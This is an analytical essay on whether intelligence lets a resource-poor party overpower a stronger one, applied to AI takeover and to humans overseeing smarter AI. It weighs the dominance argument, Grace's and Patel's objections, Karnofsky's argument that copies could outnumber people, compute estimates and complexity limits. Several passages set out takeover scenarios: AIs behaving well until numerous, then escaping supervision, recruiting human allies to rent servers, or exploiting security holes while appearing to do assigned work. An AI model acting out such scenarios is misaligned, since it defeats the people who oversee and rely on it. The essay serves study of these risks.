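# Intelligence and Power: Whether Cleverness Lets a Weaker Party Control a Stronger One

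## The question and its terms

Arguments about advanced artificial intelligence often rest on the assumption that the cleverer party in a conflict ends up in control, even if it starts with fewer people, less money and fewer weapons. The outcome of two situations depends on whether this is true. In the first, an AI that owns almost nothing faces a humanity that holds nearly all the factories, armies, bank accounts and power stations, and the question is whether the AI could take over anyway. In the second, humans who hold those things try to govern an AI cleverer than they are. They give it orders, check its work and try to prevent harm by restricting what it can reach or do, which is known as containment. These are largely the same situation seen from opposite sides, so anyone who thinks cleverness beats resources should fear the AI in the first and expect the overseers to fail in the second.

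The worry is about as old as the computer. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes a 1951 warning by the mathematician Alan Turing that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than people do, "and then where should we be?" Turing's own answer was mild. He said people would "feel greatly humbled" even if they kept the machines subservient, for instance by switching off the power. He did not claim in that remark that greater intelligence would let the machines control people.

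Turing's former colleague I. J. Good went further in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humans need ever make. An article on Gizmodo points out that people who quote this line usually drop his proviso that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good was thus assuming that humans would have to learn from the machine how to control it.

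The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) developed the idea into a book-length argument. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) quotes his definition of a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, sets a higher bar. It defines a superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work for ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. It adds that even this system would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent". Here, "superintelligence" means an AI much better than humans, or than large human organisations, at nearly all intellectual tasks. The short case for fearing one, called the dominance argument,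 is that humans rule other animals through intelligence, so a more intelligent AI could rule humans.

### Five terms

Everyday speech lets "intelligence" and "power" run together, and much of the disagreement hides in the overlap. From here on the words have these meanings:

- *Intelligence* is skill at finding actions or answers that serve a goal, given fixed knowledge, resources and authority.
- *Power* is the ability to bring about what one wants, from whatever source, including money, force, office and allies.
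- *Resources* are what a party has to act with apart from intelligence, such as people, weapons, money, machines and energy.
- *Control* is the ability to determine what another party does, against its wishes if need be.
- *Leverage* is control over a few things on which a larger party depends, or through which it coordinates.

An imagined farming valley that gets its water from one canal shows how intelligence, resources, leverage, control and power differ. An engineer passing through can see how to share the water so that every farm gains, but she owns nothing, holds no office and nobody listens to her. She has intelligence but none of the other four. An infant who has just inherited half the land has resources, but he cannot even get his own dinner. The man with the only key to the sluice gate has leverage because every farm depends on the gate. But nobody obeys him, because everyone knows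 that his own field is at the end of the canal and shutting the gate would ruin him. The constable has control because he can make any farmer turn out to dig, but he only passes on the district's orders and gets nothing that he wants himself. An old smallholder with her own spring and modest tastes has power because she can bring about everything she wants, even though she commands nobody, owns little and is not especially bright.

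An AI with few resources starts out in the engineer's position. People disagree about whether the engineer ends up running the valley, and how. She might sell advice and buy land, talk the gatekeeper out of his key, or win over the district. The key matters to both sides. According to the leverage argument, a small group can govern a much larger or stronger one by holding leverage over it. The small group could be AIs ruling humans or humans ruling AIs.

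### When intelligence means success

A well-known definition of machine intelligence makes the question nearly disappear. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected definitions from psychologists, looked for what these had in common, and concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this into mathematics. An agent picks actions; an environment answers each action with an observation and a reward, and the rewards define the goal. The agent's score is

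$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent and $\mu$ an environment. $E$ is the set of all computable environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1, and $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward the agent can expect in $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes $\mu$. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because it does superbly in one fairly complex environment and badly in almost all others. No program can compute $K$, so nobody can calculate $\Upsilon$ exactly, and the formula is a theoretical ideal rather than a usable test.

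The informal definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in many environments, is close to the definition of power, the ability to bring about what one wants. Anyone who adopts this definition of intelligence has nearly answered the question of whether intelligence brings power, because a party that keeps failing to get what it wants would count as less intelligent for that reason. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) makes a related complaint, that definitions of this kind appear to concern only the final outcome and leave out how an agent acquires and uses the ability. Legg and Hutter would not see this as a flaw. They write that what matters in practice is "how well something works", and on their view a machine that looked up every answer in an absurdly large table would be as intelligent as an ingenious one with the same score.

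The formula is more precise than the slogan. It compares agents that face the same environments and have the same actions available. Money and armed opponents are part of the environment, $\mu$, not the agent, $\pi$, so an agent with a high score can still face an environment where no available action gains it anything. Legg and Hutter also give an example of a good choice that leads to a bad outcome. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" The player keeps the note after a yes and loses it after a no. By the thirteenth round, any intelligent player says yes, not knowing that the questioner will respond to a thirteenth yes by shooting the player. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive.

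Mathematical work on power shows how near the two ideas are and where they part. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses a measure that Heitzig and Potham derived from axioms. Without the symbols for how the parties behave, it reads

$$I(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C(s,g)^{\zeta}$$

where $C(s,g)$ is how reliably a person in situation $s$ can attain goal $g$, and the exponent $\zeta$, which is greater than 1, favours reliable attainment over uncertain attainment. Both formulas add up success over a range of possibilities. But this one scores a situation, whoever's goals turn out to be at stake, and $\Upsilon$ scores a chooser. An inheritance would raise the first and leave the second where it was.

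The narrower definition of intelligence used here follows John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, whose *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) calls intelligence "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals". The other parts are knowledge, means and authority. The definition holds these fixed only at the start, because intelligence is useful largely because it gets people more of them. If two parties start with the same facts, money and office, the more intelligent one is the one that chooses better. Whatever it gains afterwards is an effect of its intelligence, and the size of that effect has to be determined from evidence.

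### Intelligence as a computational resource

A computational resource is something a calculation uses, such as time, memory, or elementary operations like adding or comparing two numbers. Opening a four-digit bicycle lock by brute force takes up to 10,000 tries. At one try a second, that takes nearly three hours, plus enough memory to recall the last number tried. A fifth digit would multiply the maximum time by ten. Trying numbers faster would help, and so would a better method. If each wheel gave slightly at its correct digit, forty tries would be enough to open the four-digit lock.

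Treating intelligence as a computational resource assumes that a cleverer party is equivalent to one that can perform more operations before it has to act. The assumption is attractive because "how much does being cleverer help?" is a vague question, while computer science has theorems about how much extra computation helps on a particular problem. The complexity argument, which holds that hard computational problems keep any superintelligence from greatly outperforming humans, depends on this assumption. AI researchers do something similar when they measure progress. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing, spending on hardware grows by a factor of 2.5, and better algorithms make each operation three times as effective. They multiply the three factors and round down to a tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute", a measure that treats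 better algorithms as equivalent to more hardware.

The exchange of speed for intelligence has limits, and Hutter himself has described several. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) observes that if an agent and its surroundings speed up equally, only the pace of their interaction changes. If the agent alone speeds up, it has more time to think about each observation but fewer observations to think about, so thinking harder about the same evidence may eventually gain little. Extra computation also helps only if the agent's method uses it well, and some methods stop improving before they reach the best answer. In tic-tac-toe, where perfect play is easy to learn, two perfect players can differ in speed but not in intelligence.

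Researchers also disagree about whether the definition of intelligence should include the efficient use of resources. Legg and Hutter leave it out. In their view, a rat that solved problems as well as a human would not be more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) includes it, defining intelligence as a capacity bounded by finite energy, time and memory. The bounded definition fits a contest between two parties better, since even a perfect plan is useless if it comes too late. It also highlights that intelligence and resources are much harder to separate in an AI than in a person. Computers are resources, like tractors or rifles, but an AI that gets more of them can think faster or run more copies of itself.

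### Cleverer at what?

Calling one party cleverer assumes that the two can be ranked by intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that intelligences fall on a single scale. They define intelligence, much as Legg and Hutter do, as the capacity to achieve goals in environments through the use of information. But goals and environments vary so widely that getting a single number requires someone to sort tasks into types and decide how much each type counts. One model might give an intelligence level of 3.56, and an equally plausible one a very different figure. They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things, subhuman at others, and prone to surprising errors even in fields where it shows superhuman insight. One of their examples is image classifiers, which identify objects under a huge range of conditions but fail on a picture with changes that no human eye can detect.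 Chilson and Schwitzgebel think such failures are no better evidence against general intelligence than optical illusions are in humans.

Legg and Hutter propose the weights $2^{-K(\mu)}$, which they chose to avoid favouring any culture or species. This only partly answers the objection. $K$ depends on which reference computer runs the programs, and they concede that a different computer can change the relative intelligence of two agents, though they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines. The weights also rest on Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses, which *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects as a motivation for the measure.

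The objection matters less if one party is better at every task, because ranking the two then doesn't require weighting the tasks. Definitions of superintelligence describe something close to this. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think a system with uneven abilities is much more likely. Such an AI could surpass every living mathematician and still misjudge the people who can switch it off. The question is then which tasks decide a struggle for control. These presumably include planning, persuasion, breaking into computers and detecting lies.

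Genewein and colleagues judge the AI models of late 2026 superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to count as human-level across the board. They report that AI has proved that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time, and has produced a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on quantum speed-ups. They also report that AI has moved Bun, a program of about 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and has found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel and drafted patches for them.

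### Whether AI's gain is humanity's loss

Many arguments about AI takeover move directly from an AI acquiring a great deal of power to humans losing theirs. The philosopher Adam Bales examines that step in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024). He borrows a rough definition of power from Joseph Carlsmith: anything, such as money or general-purpose technology, that helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives. The definition given above has the same core idea but depends on what the party itself wants. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) notes that defining power by a party's wants is natural in ordinary speech but awkward for prediction, since someone who does not know an AI's goals needs a measure of power that does not depend on them.

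Bales distinguishes power-to, the capacity to do a broad range of things, from power-over, the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not (control, in the terms above). When one party holds illegitimate power over another, the other is always disempowered. But one party can gain power-to without disempowering anyone. A researcher who cures cancer grows rich and can do more than before, and the patients can do more too. The usual reason for expecting AIs to seek power is that power helps with almost any goal, which is a claim about power-to. Inferring directly from this that humans will be disempowered is invalid, because it treats a claim about power-to as one about power-over.

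Bales still describes three ways in which humans might lose out: domination, where AIs exercise illegitimate control over people; incapacitation, where people can no longer build decent day-to-day lives; and disenfranchisement, where humanity loses its influence over the course of civilisation. An AI seeking power-to could bring about any of them. It might take resources that people need, or try to control people to use their labour or stop them interfering.

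The route through control, however, needs further premises. The AI's abilities must fall in a middle range, because an AI that is too weak cannot control anyone, and one that is strong enough has little to gain from human labour and little to fear from human anger (though Bales grants that an AI that strong might change the world in dangerous ways without controlling anybody). The case is also simplest if force brings greater gains than trade, which between nations it often does not. Much also depends on how broad the AI's goals are. A stock-trading system whose goal is ever more money, with no limit on when or how, has a reason to shape civilisation, whereas a system whose goal is to give sound advice on one trade within the next minute has hardly any. Bales finds that the most radical forms of human disempowerment would require AI to gain extreme power, and that the case for expecting this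 is still speculative.

How much power an AI would want is also uncertain. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states a theorem that extra options can never lower the best result an agent can expect, provided that the old options stay available, keep their value and become no harder or riskier to choose. Real resources seldom meet those conditions, because they take effort to get and bring risks, so having more is not automatically better. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that most people pursue money, but far fewer would rob a bank for it, and almost none seek total and permanent control over humanity. A proof that AIs will want some power would not explain why they would want that much. Whether a clever enough party could gain such control if it wanted to is a separate question.

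## Whether intelligence is what brings power

The usual reason for thinking that a clever enough AI could take control is the dominance argument. AISafety.info, a website that introduces newcomers to AI risk, gives a short version. It starts from an AI that has already concluded that controlling the world would serve its aims. A weak AI in that position might just obey, and one about as powerful as humanity might make deals. A sufficiently capable one might try to seize control, and the argument concerns whether it could succeed. Laid out in steps:

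1. Intelligence confers a kind of power.
2. Humans have power over chimpanzees because humans are smarter. If all the world's chimpanzees joined forces, humans would defeat them despite being physically weaker, and would still win if the numbers were equal.
3. A superintelligence would have the same sort of advantage over humans.
4. The real world offers a huge space of strategies, so a better searcher can find winning ones that humans would not have predicted.
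5. Therefore a superintelligence could win a conflict with humanity.

Premise 4 is meant for people who ask exactly how the AI would do it. Someone playing chess against the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen can predict that they will lose, but not which moves will beat them, because anyone who could reliably predict those moves would play as well as he does. AISafety.info lists things an AI might combine: making money, persuading people, breaking into computers, copying itself and inventing weapons. Its example of making money is Satoshi Nakamoto, the anonymous inventor of Bitcoin, who made billions without doing anything that required being human.

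But Carlsen and his opponent start with the same pieces, whereas the AI starts with almost nothing. The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 2, the only one that rests on a real case of one party dominating another. AISafety.info also defines intelligence more broadly than puzzle-solving, to include any trait that helps with making effective decisions. This makes premise 1 easier to accept but premise 3 harder to establish, since an AI with uneven abilities might not be ahead in all of these traits.

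### What humans have that chimpanzees lack

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, rejects the explanation in premise 2. She accepts that intellect helps, but thinks humans are powerful largely because they share and accumulate discoveries. She compares Alice, a genius in the stone age, with Bob, an average American of this century. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can get drinks from across the oceans, along with furniture, electronics and information. Much of Bob's power came from the intelligence of Alice and everyone who lived between them, not from his own. Bob also has banks and instant messaging to help him coordinate with millions of strangers, while Alice had at best an occasional meeting of several tribes.

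The imagined war against an equal number of chimpanzees doesn't settle which explanation is right, because the humans still have their rifles and radios. A fairer test of individual brains would use humans who had grown up without language, tools or anything else learned from other people, and it is far from obvious that they would win.

If Grace is right, matching one human brain brings very little by itself. She sums up what human-level intelligence achieves without a society as "A piece of rope after millions of lifetimes." An AI that can read the internet inherits much of society's knowledge. But people also get power from society through jobs, wages, legal rights and being listened to, and humans may choose not to give an AI any of those. For example, an AI doesn't grow richer by working if its owners keep the proceeds.

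Grace also thinks people confuse what a mind can do with what a society can do. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann among them. So nobody should expect an entity somewhat smarter than a person to build even better weapons alone. She allows an exception for work that depends on the best individual. If the hardest mathematics problem any human can solve is at level 9, humanity as a whole can't solve one at level 10, and the first AI that can has overtaken everybody at once. The proofs of open problems that Genewein and colleagues list fit this exception, but equipping an army does not.

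She adds cases where greater intelligence fails to produce control. Elephants do not rule gnats. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, which is a useful sum but a far smaller advantage than a president has over a voter. The less intelligent party can even control the more intelligent one, as in Geoffrey Hinton's example of a baby whose mother does what it wants. The elephant example is weak evidence, since elephants have no use for control over gnats. The income figures are better evidence, but a defender of the dominance argument can reply that humans are too similar in ability for us to learn much from comparing them.

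Grace doubts this reply because of chess, where the difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts the expected score. The best and worst human players are about 2,000 points apart. The gap between random moves and amateur play is roughly guessed to be between 400 and 2,800 points. The range of human skill may therefore be as wide as the range below it. Still, people spend years training at chess, so the spread in general intelligence could be narrower.

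### Why the cleverest people are not in charge

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used politics to make a related case in May 2026. Someone had asked him what intelligence was, and he had called it the ability to achieve goals across many domains, which is close to Legg and Hutter's definition. The questioner replied that Donald Trump would then be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel conceded that he had in effect defined intelligence as power, which would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract concepts, the most powerful people clearly don't have the most of it. Patel suggests that extreme power might correlate less with that skill than with height.

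Patel thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work together. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the US government legitimate, and it gives him a lot of authority. Patel thinks games like Go and Diplomacy have misled people about this, because their designers set out to reward strategic reasoning and little else. He doesn't deny that an AI could have a politician's skills and drives. But companies make AIs smarter by training them on valuable tasks such as coding, and he sees no strong link between skill at those tasks and power.

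The observation that rulers are not geniuses is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because the most powerful people would be bright but unremarkable even if intelligence did help people gain power. Suppose intelligence and power both followed bell curves and had a correlation of 0.3. A person at the one-in-ten-million level of power would be about 5.2 standard deviations above average in power, but on average only $0.3 \times 5.2 \approx 1.56$ above average in intelligence. That is an IQ of about 123, which about 6% of people exceed. Real power is much more unequal than a bell curve, but the most powerful people would still be unremarkable in intelligence whenever success depends on several traits.

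Patel's other evidence comes from the economist Garett Jones, who points out that a person's IQ correlates only modestly with their income, while a country's average IQ correlates strongly with how well the country does. Patel's explanation is that intelligence spills over to other people. People in smarter societies save and cooperate more, and together they can manage projects as complicated as making semiconductors or a space shuttle. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor and was buried in an unmarked grave, but Britain had many people like him, and they helped it build a global empire.

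The national figures are weaker evidence than the individual ones, because researchers in some countries tested small or unrepresentative samples and because wealth itself raises scores through schooling and nutrition. If the contrast holds anyway, it suggests that power comes more from a large population of clever workers than from a lone genius. Patel likewise expects automated firms to outcompete everyone in ordinary capitalist ways, rather than a single AI to outthink everyone.

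### Locks and keys

*Intelligence as Privilege Escalation*, an essay from the online rationalist community, describes authority more concretely. A rich person controls resources because bank accounts and companies respond to that person's passwords, fingerprints and identity documents. These are the person's own attributes, but they matter only because someone arranged the world to respond to them. The essay calls this "keyholder" power. Aristocratic manners can also be keys, as can skill at golf, which helps insiders recognise each other because it takes money and leisure to acquire.

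Intelligence does something else in this picture. It works like privilege escalation, the computer-security term for gaining permissions that nobody meant to grant. A clever outsider finds a way around the lock. But most growth in power comes from power already held, because assets are easier to grow for someone who has assets. As an equation, with $P$ for power and $k$ for its growth rate,

$$\frac{dP}{dt} = kP, \qquad \text{so} \qquad P(t) = P(0)\,e^{kt}$$

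Two parties with the same $k$ keep the same ratio of power. Cleverness helps the weaker one catch up only if it raises $k$ or makes $P$ jump. The time needed is the logarithm of the initial ratio divided by the difference between the growth rates. A party that starts with a millionth of its rival's wealth and doubles it every year, while the rival grows by 3% a year, draws level after about 21 years, which gives the rival time to notice. Grace knows of no theoretical reason why a party with more intelligence should gain on one with more of everything else.

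A sudden jump in power would avoid the wait. *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* leaves open whether any individual has made a really drastic and rapid one since humans began allocating resources through privileges (the conquistadors don't count, because they worked in groups). Jumps may also get harder as access to more of the natural world is restricted. Chimpanzees had no such restrictions for humans to get past, so the human rise over other animals doesn't show how difficult that is. The essay still predicts that a superintelligence far enough ahead of everyone else could make such a jump, for instance by inventing nanotechnology, though this is a guess about technology that nobody has built.

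There is better evidence about software locks. The nearly one thousand flaws that AI found in the Linux kernel were literally privilege-escalation flaws. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked out the attacks from security fixes that had not yet reached users, and it needed no human input. In the same test, it failed to produce an attack on Chrome. An AI that can do this can gain access to many computer systems. But stealing a president's password does not make someone president, because much authority consists of other people's agreement.

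### When one AI is a collective

Grace and Patel both locate power in groups. The main reply is that power does come from groups, but an AI is already a group, or can become one as soon as it gets enough computers. The Manhattan Project could not make a second von Neumann, but an AI is a file that can be copied. Genewein and colleagues point out that a computer can copy its memories along with its program, so each new copy starts with everything the original has learned. Copies with the same design can also pool their learning directly. Each works out how its experience should change its internal settings, and all of them then adopt the average change. Human culture is passed on through speech and writing, which lose a lot of information, and Genewein and colleagues find it plausible that AI culture would eventually develop much faster. But they note that watching a record of someone else's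 choices may not be enough to learn how to choose.

Grace anticipates this reply. Her best guess is that AIs would be better than humans at coordinating and at extracting what they need from the shared stock of knowledge. She concludes that AIs are probably "at least as likely to outperform humans" under her objection as under the usual argument, so the objection changes the explanation more than the forecast. The outcome then depends on how much thinking the AIs do in total. She says that AIs that are together slightly more capable than von Neumann probably can't take over the world, but that AIs as capable as a million human civilisations probably can.

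A crowd of copies is one party only if its members work together. Whether superintelligent AIs would cooperate was the main disagreement in a 2023 debate between the programmer George Hotz and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk. They argued over the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. Hotz thought that superintelligent AIs would betray each other in a game played once. Yudkowsky thought they would have every reason to find a way to cooperate and would be smart enough to find one. Theorists have designed programs that cooperate after reading each other's source code and that a cheat can't exploit. But Hotz said source code is the last thing he would hand over in a negotiation, and in practice each side would also have to verify that the code it saw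 was the code the other was running.

Copies of a single AI avoid much of this difficulty. They know each other's code, and if they all want the same state of the world, none of them gains by betraying the rest. The dilemma would come back if each copy wanted something for itself, such as its own survival.

### How many copies could run

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky (2022) argues that AIs could defeat humanity by numbers alone, without being superintelligent. He assumes only an AI that can do roughly what a remote human worker can. Developing such a system takes far more computation than running it, so whoever develops the first one will own enough hardware to run a great many copies.

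His figures come from a report by Ajeya Cotra, who estimated the computation needed for powerful AI partly by comparison with the brain. Karnofsky supposes that such an AI arrives around 2036, takes $10^{30}$ operations to train and needs $10^{14}$ operations a second to run. Then

$$\frac{10^{30}\ \text{operations}}{10^{14}\ \text{operations per second}} = 10^{16}\ \text{seconds} \approx 300\ \text{million years}$$

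The computation used to train the AI would therefore be enough to run 300 million copies for a year each. If training took a year, the developer could start all of them on the same machines the day after it ended. Karnofsky writes that this workforce would be more than a thousand times the staff of Google or Intel, more than a hundred times the active and reserve strength of the US armed forces, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware, and research how to run more copies on the hardware they had.

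The number of copies is proportional to the computation used for training and inversely proportional to the computation needed to run each copy. If a copy needed ten times as much computation to run, there would be 30 million copies. The training computation is also very large. All the AI chips in the world in March 2026, running at full capacity, would have needed over nine months to perform $10^{30}$ operations.

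*The Adolescence of Technology*, a 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, gives a smaller estimate for an earlier date. It describes an AI whose training hardware could run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei bases the number of copies on the size of the computer clusters expected by about 2027. A million copies would do as much thinking as 10 to 100 million people, though he notes that slow experiments and software might hold them back.

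### All the brains and all the chips

Hotz also compared the computing capacity of humanity with that of its machines, and found the totals reassuring. He put all the world's computers at $2 \times 10^{21}$ operations a second and all human brains at $1.6 \times 10^{26}$, or $2 \times 10^{16}$ for each of 8 billion people. Human brains therefore had 80,000 times the capacity, a lead of about 16 doublings. He estimated that computing capacity doubled every four years, so the machines would need more than sixty years to catch up. He couldn't tell whether people or machines worked together better, so he treated them as equal in that respect. He expected a slow and predictable rise, with an economy that might eventually double every two years.

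Current figures change the result considerably. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that on 31 March 2026 the world had AI chips equivalent to 20.2 million Nvidia H100s. The H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can perform about $2 \times 10^{15}$ low-precision operations a second, so the world total is about $4 \times 10^{22}$ such operations a second.

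The brain is harder to measure, because nobody knows which of its processes a computer would have to imitate. Joseph Carlsmith reviewed the evidence in 2020 and found plausible estimates from $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ operations a second. He thought $10^{15}$ would more likely than not be enough, given the right software. The table compares the chips of March 2026 with 8 billion brains. Its last column uses the growth rate from Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, about 3.3 times a year since 2022.

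| Operations per second to match a brain | Brains that the chips could match | As a share of humanity | Year of parity if growth continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{13}$ | 4 billion | 1/2 | 2026 |
| $10^{14}$ | 400 million | 1/20 | 2028 |
| $10^{15}$ | 40 million | 1/200 | 2030 |
| $10^{16}$ | 4 million | 1/2,000 | 2032 |
| $10^{17}$ | 400,000 | 1/20,000 | 2034 |

With Hotz's own figure for the brain, the machines are behind by a factor of 4,000. Closing that gap would take 12 doublings, or until 2033 at seven months each. (The two totals for machines are not quite comparable, since Hotz counted all computers and Epoch AI counts only specialised AI chips.) The uncertainty about the brain spans a factor of 10,000 but moves the date by only eight years, because the growth is exponential.

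Growth may slow. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown by about 2.5 times a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. If growth in the total stock slowed to that rate, parity would come in 2037 on the highest estimate for the brain. But counting operations understates what newer chips can do. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times, while raw computing power grew 2.6 times.

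Better algorithms also reduce the number of operations that a task takes. Genewein and colleagues include this in their figure of tenfold yearly growth in effective compute. Over ten years, that growth would multiply effective compute by 10 billion, so for every copy of an AI that can run today, there could be more copies than there are people. Even if spending on hardware stopped growing, they expect the computing cost of a fixed job to fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $15,000 in eight years and just under $1,000 in ten. They say the number of copies might grow more slowly, mainly because more capable AIs may each need much more computation.

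These totals are a poor measure of strength in a conflict. Brains use much of their capacity for seeing and moving, and all 8 billion people have never worked toward one goal. Epoch AI's estimates assume each chip runs at its theoretical peak, and *AI Chip Sales* gives most of them a margin of error of about 1.5 times in either direction. It also counts chips on delivery, when they may not be running yet. But an AI wouldn't need to match all of humanity to outnumber any organisation that opposed it. At $10^{16}$ operations per brain, the March 2026 chip total is already equivalent to more people than serve in the US armed forces.

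### Whether the AI would still be the weaker party

For now, humans own the chips, and copies of an AI working for a company are among that company's resources. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, enough to match the computation of about 3.4 million brains if each performs $10^{15}$ operations a second. Few of those chips are likely to be idle. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. A copy working for its own ends would therefore have to displace paying work, and customers might complain. The hardware is also concentrated. By Bogaart and colleagues' count, 72% of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 went to the United States, and the largest site in May 2026, Meta's Prometheus, held nearly 4% of the March world total. Anyone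 who can cut the power to a few dozen such sites has leverage over any AI that runs there.

Karnofsky takes the off switch seriously but doesn't think it would be enough. In his scenario, AIs behave well until they are numerous, then look for somewhere safe to run. They might recruit human allies to rent servers for them, or exploit security holes in a company's own systems while appearing to do their assigned work. He thinks the danger could be greater in some ways if people had cautiously run only a few AIs, because a single escaped AI would face little competition for unused computers. The shortage that Sevilla describes makes this second scenario less likely at present, but it makes the first more likely because it means people are running as many copies as they can.

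Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI development, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that if a handful of companies each ran a million copies of one to three AIs, about ten minds would "get to decide almost everything". Copies of the same AI can coordinate more easily than any human movement of the same size. But they also share the same blind spots, so a million copies might be worth much less than a million different people. A method that detected bad intentions in one copy might also work on all the others.

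If the AIs came to outnumber humans and run most of the economy, they would win because the larger and richer side usually wins. Karnofsky's argument doesn't require them to be cleverer than people. Intelligence would still have mattered earlier, since nobody would build data centres for copies that couldn't do useful work, and the copies might need skill to escape supervision. But unlike the argument about chimpanzees, this one predicts danger from AIs that are no smarter than their owners, and it implies that humans would have time to act while the number of AIs grows.

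The dominance argument is needed for the earlier period, when an AI controls few copies of itself and people can still turn off the machines. Whether the AI could win during that period depends on how much better than humans it could be at finding a plan, and on how much a better plan would help a side with almost no resources. We can learn little about either from the chimpanzees, because the humans who beat them had better weapons as well as better plans.

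## Whether computational complexity limits a superintelligence

Finding a better plan means searching through possibilities, and some searches grow so fast that even a far more capable searcher gets hardly any further than its rival. Computational complexity theory is the mathematical study of how much work a problem takes, especially how the number of steps grows with the problem's size, $n$. For a driver planning a delivery round, $n$ is the number of stops.

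Suppose a computer has time for a trillion steps, which takes about 17 minutes at a billion steps a second. The table shows the largest problem it could solve with that many steps and with a million times as many.

| Steps needed | Largest $n$ with $10^{12}$ steps | Largest $n$ with $10^{18}$ steps |
|---|---|---|
| $n^2$ | 1 million | 1 billion |
| $n^3$ | 10,000 | 1 million |
| $2^n$ | 39 | 59 |
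| $n!$ (every possible order of $n$ items) | 14 | 19 |

If a method needs $n^2$ steps to solve a problem with $n$ items, a million times more computation lets it handle 1,000 times as many items. If it needs $2^n$ steps, each extra item doubles the work. Twenty doublings multiply the work by about a million, so the same increase in computation adds only about 20 items. If the outcome of a conflict depended on solving a $2^n$ problem, a party with a million times its opponent's computing power would have only a slight advantage.

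Many useful problems seem to be like this. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities. 3-SAT is to decide whether $n$ true-or-false variables can be set to meet a list of conditions, each requiring at least one of three variables to have a stated value. Both are NP-hard, which means they are at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" here means in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. Nobody knows a quick method that always works for any NP-hard problem. The P versus NP question is whether one could exist. Almost all experts think none does, but they have no proof.

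### The argument for a limit

The complexity argument is a forecast about AI based on these growth rates. The essayist Gwern Branwen quotes a version by the technologist Ramez Naam in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Naam was arguing against the idea that Good's intelligence explosion could produce a godlike AI almost overnight. He gave the example of computational chemistry, where a dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did when the field began in the 1950s, but the problems are still hard because the computation required grows much faster than the size of the molecule. He then supposed that designing intelligence is an $n^2$ problem, and concluded that an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself.

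He doesn't show the calculation, but it is easy to reconstruct. A designer with twice the ability can handle an $n^2$ problem that is $\sqrt{2}$ times larger. If the team has intelligence 1 and the AI has intelligence 2, the AI can then design a successor with intelligence $\sqrt{2}$, and

$$\frac{\sqrt{2}}{2} \approx 0.71$$

This assumes the team can design only something as intelligent as itself, but the team has just designed an AI twice as intelligent. If we start from that, the AI's successor would be $2 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 2.83$ times as intelligent as the team, or 41% more intelligent than the AI. Gwern objects more simply that the AI could get a successor as intelligent as itself by copying its own files.

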